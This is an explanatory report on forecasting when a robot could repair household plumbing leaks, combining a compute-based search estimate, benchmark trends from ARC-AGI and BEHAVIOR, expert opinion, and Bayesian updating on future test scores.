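Erdil's search formula gave a 20% chance of finding the brain's algorithm, or one as good, by 2030. If developers' total compute has grown fourfold a year since March 2025, then by October 2026 it had risen about tenfold, from his upper figure of 10^30 FLOP to 10^31. That is 14 orders of magnitude below his limit of 10^45. Five more years of the same growth would cover three of them, so the chance by the end of 2031 is 3/14, or 21%. By his original deadline of 2030, growth would cover only two, so that chance is now 2/14, or 14%.

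The forecaster then has to adjust this figure for one task.

- **Algorithm: from 21% up to 50%.** The 21% is for matching the brain in general, and a narrower method may be enough for pipes. Figure and Dyna also got large gains on household tasks from more data without changing the algorithm. An estimate much above 50% would be hard to defend while robots still can't assemble furniture.
- **Data: multiply by 40%.** This is the chance that, given an adequate algorithm, somebody collects enough of the right recordings in time. Companies can afford to, but they would have to start soon and record force as well as video.
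- **Body: multiply by 50%.** This is the chance that, given both of the above, somebody builds and tests a robot with good enough hands. The roboticist Ludovic Righetti told Hindustan Times that robotic hands can't match human ones for sensitivity. A person can find a single grain of sand by touch. Tau's robot can't climb stairs, which is a problem if the shut-off valve is in the basement.

The result is 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.5, or 10%. Erdil halved his own figure to allow for errors in the model, but the forecaster can include that uncertainty in the range instead.

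| Input | Low | Central | High | Forecast if only this input changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithm | 21% | 50% | 80% | 4% to 16% |
| Data | 10% | 40% | 70% | 2.5% to 17.5% |
| Body | 30% | 50% | 80% | 6% to 16% |

Data moves the forecast most. Setting every input to its lowest value gives 0.6%, and setting every input to its highest gives 45%, but all three are unlikely to be wrong in the same direction. If the errors are independent, a reasonable overall range is about 2% to 24%. (To get it, take the logarithm of each input's ratio to its central value, square the logarithms, add them and take the square root.)

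The 10% comes mostly from judgements about robots and recordings, and the figures taken from the brain hardly affect it. If the brain were ten times faster, the forecast would stay the same, because compute isn't the obstacle. Raising the limit on evolution's computation from 10^45 to 10^51 FLOP would lower the search probability from 21% to 15%, but this matters only to someone who uses that probability without adjusting it.

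### Combining it with other forecasts

The simplest way to combine forecasts is a weighted average. Suppose the forecaster also has an expert opinion and a trend from household chores.

CBS News reports that experts predict humanoid robots will take at least five or ten years to do household tasks effectively and reliably. These predictions don't come from a survey, and plumbing is harder than most housework, so translating them into a 5% chance by the end of 2031 seems fair. Companies are more optimistic. Tau's chief executive expects to phase out human operators around 2028 or 2029, but he has a commercial incentive to be optimistic.

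The trend depends heavily on which chores one picks. On RLBench, which tests robots in controlled simulations, eWeek reports that the best method had reached an 89.4% success rate by early 2026, seven times the top result on BEHAVIOR's household tasks. BEHAVIOR is closer to plumbing because its tasks, as BEHAVIOR Challenge describes them, require the robot to search several rooms and work unaided for minutes. Suppose BEHAVIOR's trend implies a 60% chance that robots will be good at long chores by 2031, and the forecaster thinks there is a 50% chance that this skill will carry over to plumbing. The trend then contributes a forecast of 30%.

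Weighting the brain comparison at 50%, the trend at 30% and the experts at 20% gives an average of 15%. The experts get the least weight because their answers depend on how the question is asked. The trend gets less weight than the brain comparison because it is based on chores, which rarely involve tight spaces or stuck nuts.

But this average counts some evidence twice. The household results were already a reason for raising the algorithm estimate from 21% to 50%. A forecaster who wants to include them as a separate trend should first remove them from the brain comparison, which lowers that forecast to about 4% and the average to 12%. The experts have probably seen the same robot videos, so their opinion should get even less weight. It helps to list the evidence behind each forecast before averaging and cross out any repeats.

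An average can also hide the fact that one of the models is wrong. Suppose that under one model, existing algorithms only need more data, and the robot has a 40% chance by 2031. Under the other, an essential algorithm is missing, and the chance is 2%. A forecaster who thinks the first model has a 20% chance of being right ends up at about 10%, a figure that neither model supports. The forecaster should record both models' estimates as well as the average, because later results can help show which model is right. If robots only need more data, partial credit should rise as recordings accumulate. If it stays flat, the forecaster should shift weight to the second model.

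### How quickly scores rise after the first success

A forecaster also needs some idea of what usually follows a score just above zero. Scores on the ARC-AGI benchmarks have sometimes risen very fast. ARC-AGI-2 consists of coloured-grid puzzles whose rules must be worked out from a few examples. Leading AI systems scored 3.0% on it in May 2025 and 84.6% in February 2026. *ARC Prize 2025* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026) reports two results from between those dates, 31% for Google's Gemini 3 Pro and 54% for the same model with additional software that made it check and refine its answers.

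Some of that rise may come from practice on similar puzzles. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the benchmarks, noticed that Gemini 3 used the correct number for each colour although nobody had given it the code. The foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) treats this as strong evidence that the model's training included ARC data.

ARC-AGI-3 replaces the puzzles with small games that have no instructions. To score each level, the number of moves a person takes is divided by the number the AI takes, and the result is squared, so an AI that takes twice as many moves as a person gets 25%. Later levels count for more, so an AI that finished only the first of five levels in every game, taking twice as many moves as a person, would score 1.7%. The best model at the release in March 2026, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.50%.

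Scores for the next models showed no sign of rising. A blog post, *ARC-AGI-3 shows there is still a huge gap*, lists 0.43% for GPT-5.5 and 0.18% for Opus 4.7. GPT-5.6 Sol later reached 7.8%, according to TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*. In September, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% under the same conditions, which gave a model little help beyond letting it keep its own notes between moves. The March tests had also given models little help.

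Testing the models with more help would have given an earlier sign. *ARC-AGI-3* reports that in a variant of one game, Opus 4.6 scored 0.0% alone and 97.1% with software that researchers had built around it. In another game it scored 0.0% either way. The ARC Prize Foundation had also expected AI systems to need many more moves than people even after they learned to win. Its report *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* describes a more abrupt pattern, in which a model that has worked out a game's rules usually plays about as efficiently as a person.

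Scores on other tests rose much more slowly. ARC-AGI-1 appeared in 2019, and the winner of its first competition, in 2020, got about 20% by searching through combinations of hand-written operations. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026) reports that performance stayed below 20% until 2024, when the best competition entry passed 50%. Anyone who took the 2020 score as the start of a rapid climb would have been about four years early. Language models that don't reason at length before answering still did poorly on ARC-AGI-1 in March 2026.

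By Dollar's account, robotic grasping is a physical skill that has improved slowly. Progress on BEHAVIOR, where the result was 12.4%, may turn out to be slow too, but one year's results aren't enough to tell.

Chollet and colleagues argue that AI reasoning systems can reliably automate a task when their training covers enough of the relevant knowledge and the task provides a signal of whether an answer is right. Leak repair provides that signal, but training covers little of the knowledge it requires, so a plumbing forecast should give the slow cases at least as much weight as ARC-AGI-2 and ARC-AGI-3.

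### Revising the forecast after a test

Suppose testers run the plumbing test in October 2027 and a robot repairs 3 of 100 leaks. Its true success rate is probably between 0.6% and 8.5%. To revise the forecast, the forecaster uses Bayes' rule, which compares how likely the result was if the robot will pass by 2031 with how likely it was if the robot won't:

P(pass | score) = P(score | pass) × P(pass) / [P(score | pass) × P(pass) + P(score | no pass) × P(no pass)]

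The initial forecast is a 10% chance that the robot will pass by 2031. We assume that the chance of seeing a small first score in 2027, such as three successes, is 30% if the robot is going to pass by 2031 and 5% if it isn't. Seeing that score would then raise the forecast from 10% to 0.03 / (0.03 + 0.045), or 40%.

The 5% is the figure most open to dispute. If robots often manage a few repairs and then stall for years, as scores on ARC-AGI-1 did, a small first score might be 15% likely even when no pass is coming. The forecast would then rise only to 18%. The histories of other benchmarks are useful mainly for estimating the figure set here at 5%, and a forecaster who looked only at benchmarks where scores rose fast would set it too low.

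Suppose instead that every robot scores zero in both 2027 and 2028. A robot could still pass later, since scores can jump within months. If two zeros are 60% likely when a robot will pass by 2031 and 95% likely when none will, the forecast falls from 10% to about 7%. Partial credit makes the same two years more informative. If robots also stop improving at finding leaks and removing parts, the combined result might be 20% likely when a robot will pass by 2031 and 80% likely when none will, which would lower the forecast from 10% to 3%.

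The search formula can give a misleading result if the deadline moves. Two more years of fourfold annual growth would use up 1.2 of the remaining 14 orders of magnitude. For the fixed deadline of 2031, the search probability would fall from 21% to 14%, as it should after more failure. But for someone who always looks five years ahead, it would rise to 23%, because five years of growth would cover a larger share of the remaining distance. A forecaster should therefore keep the original deadline when checking whether the forecast has gone up or down. The drop to 14% also reflects the same failures as the two zeros, so the forecaster should use only one of them.

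### Handing over to the measured trend

Suppose the robots that repaired 3 of 100 leaks in 2027 repair 9 of 100 in 2028. A straight line adds six repairs a year and reaches 50 after about seven more years. But scores between 0% and 100% usually follow an S-shaped curve, so extending the odds (successes divided by failures) is better. The odds rose from 3/97 to 9/91, a factor of 3.2. At that rate they reach even odds, or 50 repairs, after two more years, in 2030. Whether the robots meet the deadline therefore depends on which curve is used, and two scores are too few to choose between them.

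The forecaster can keep revising the original forecast by Bayes' rule until three conditions hold, and then switch to the trend:

1. At least three rounds of testing under the same conditions have produced successes.
2. The latest round has at least ten successes in 100, which narrows the likely true rate to between about 5% and 18%.
3. A curve fitted to the earlier rounds predicted the latest score to within its margin of error.

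These thresholds are a rule of thumb. Switching is better than averaging at this stage, because the revised forecast already includes the test scores, and an average would count them twice.

The first condition requires the same test conditions because changing them can look like years of progress. In ARC Prize's tests, GPT-6 Astra scored from 17.5% to 62.7% depending on how much reasoning it did before each move, and up to 99.9% when it could use OpenAI's own system for managing its memory. A plumbing robot could also do better with brighter lights or newer pipes.

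The rule would have been too slow for ARC-AGI-3, where almost the whole rise happened within six months. Annual tests could have missed it entirely. Once any robot repairs a single leak unaided, testers should repeat the test every few months, even if that means using twenty houses instead of a hundred.
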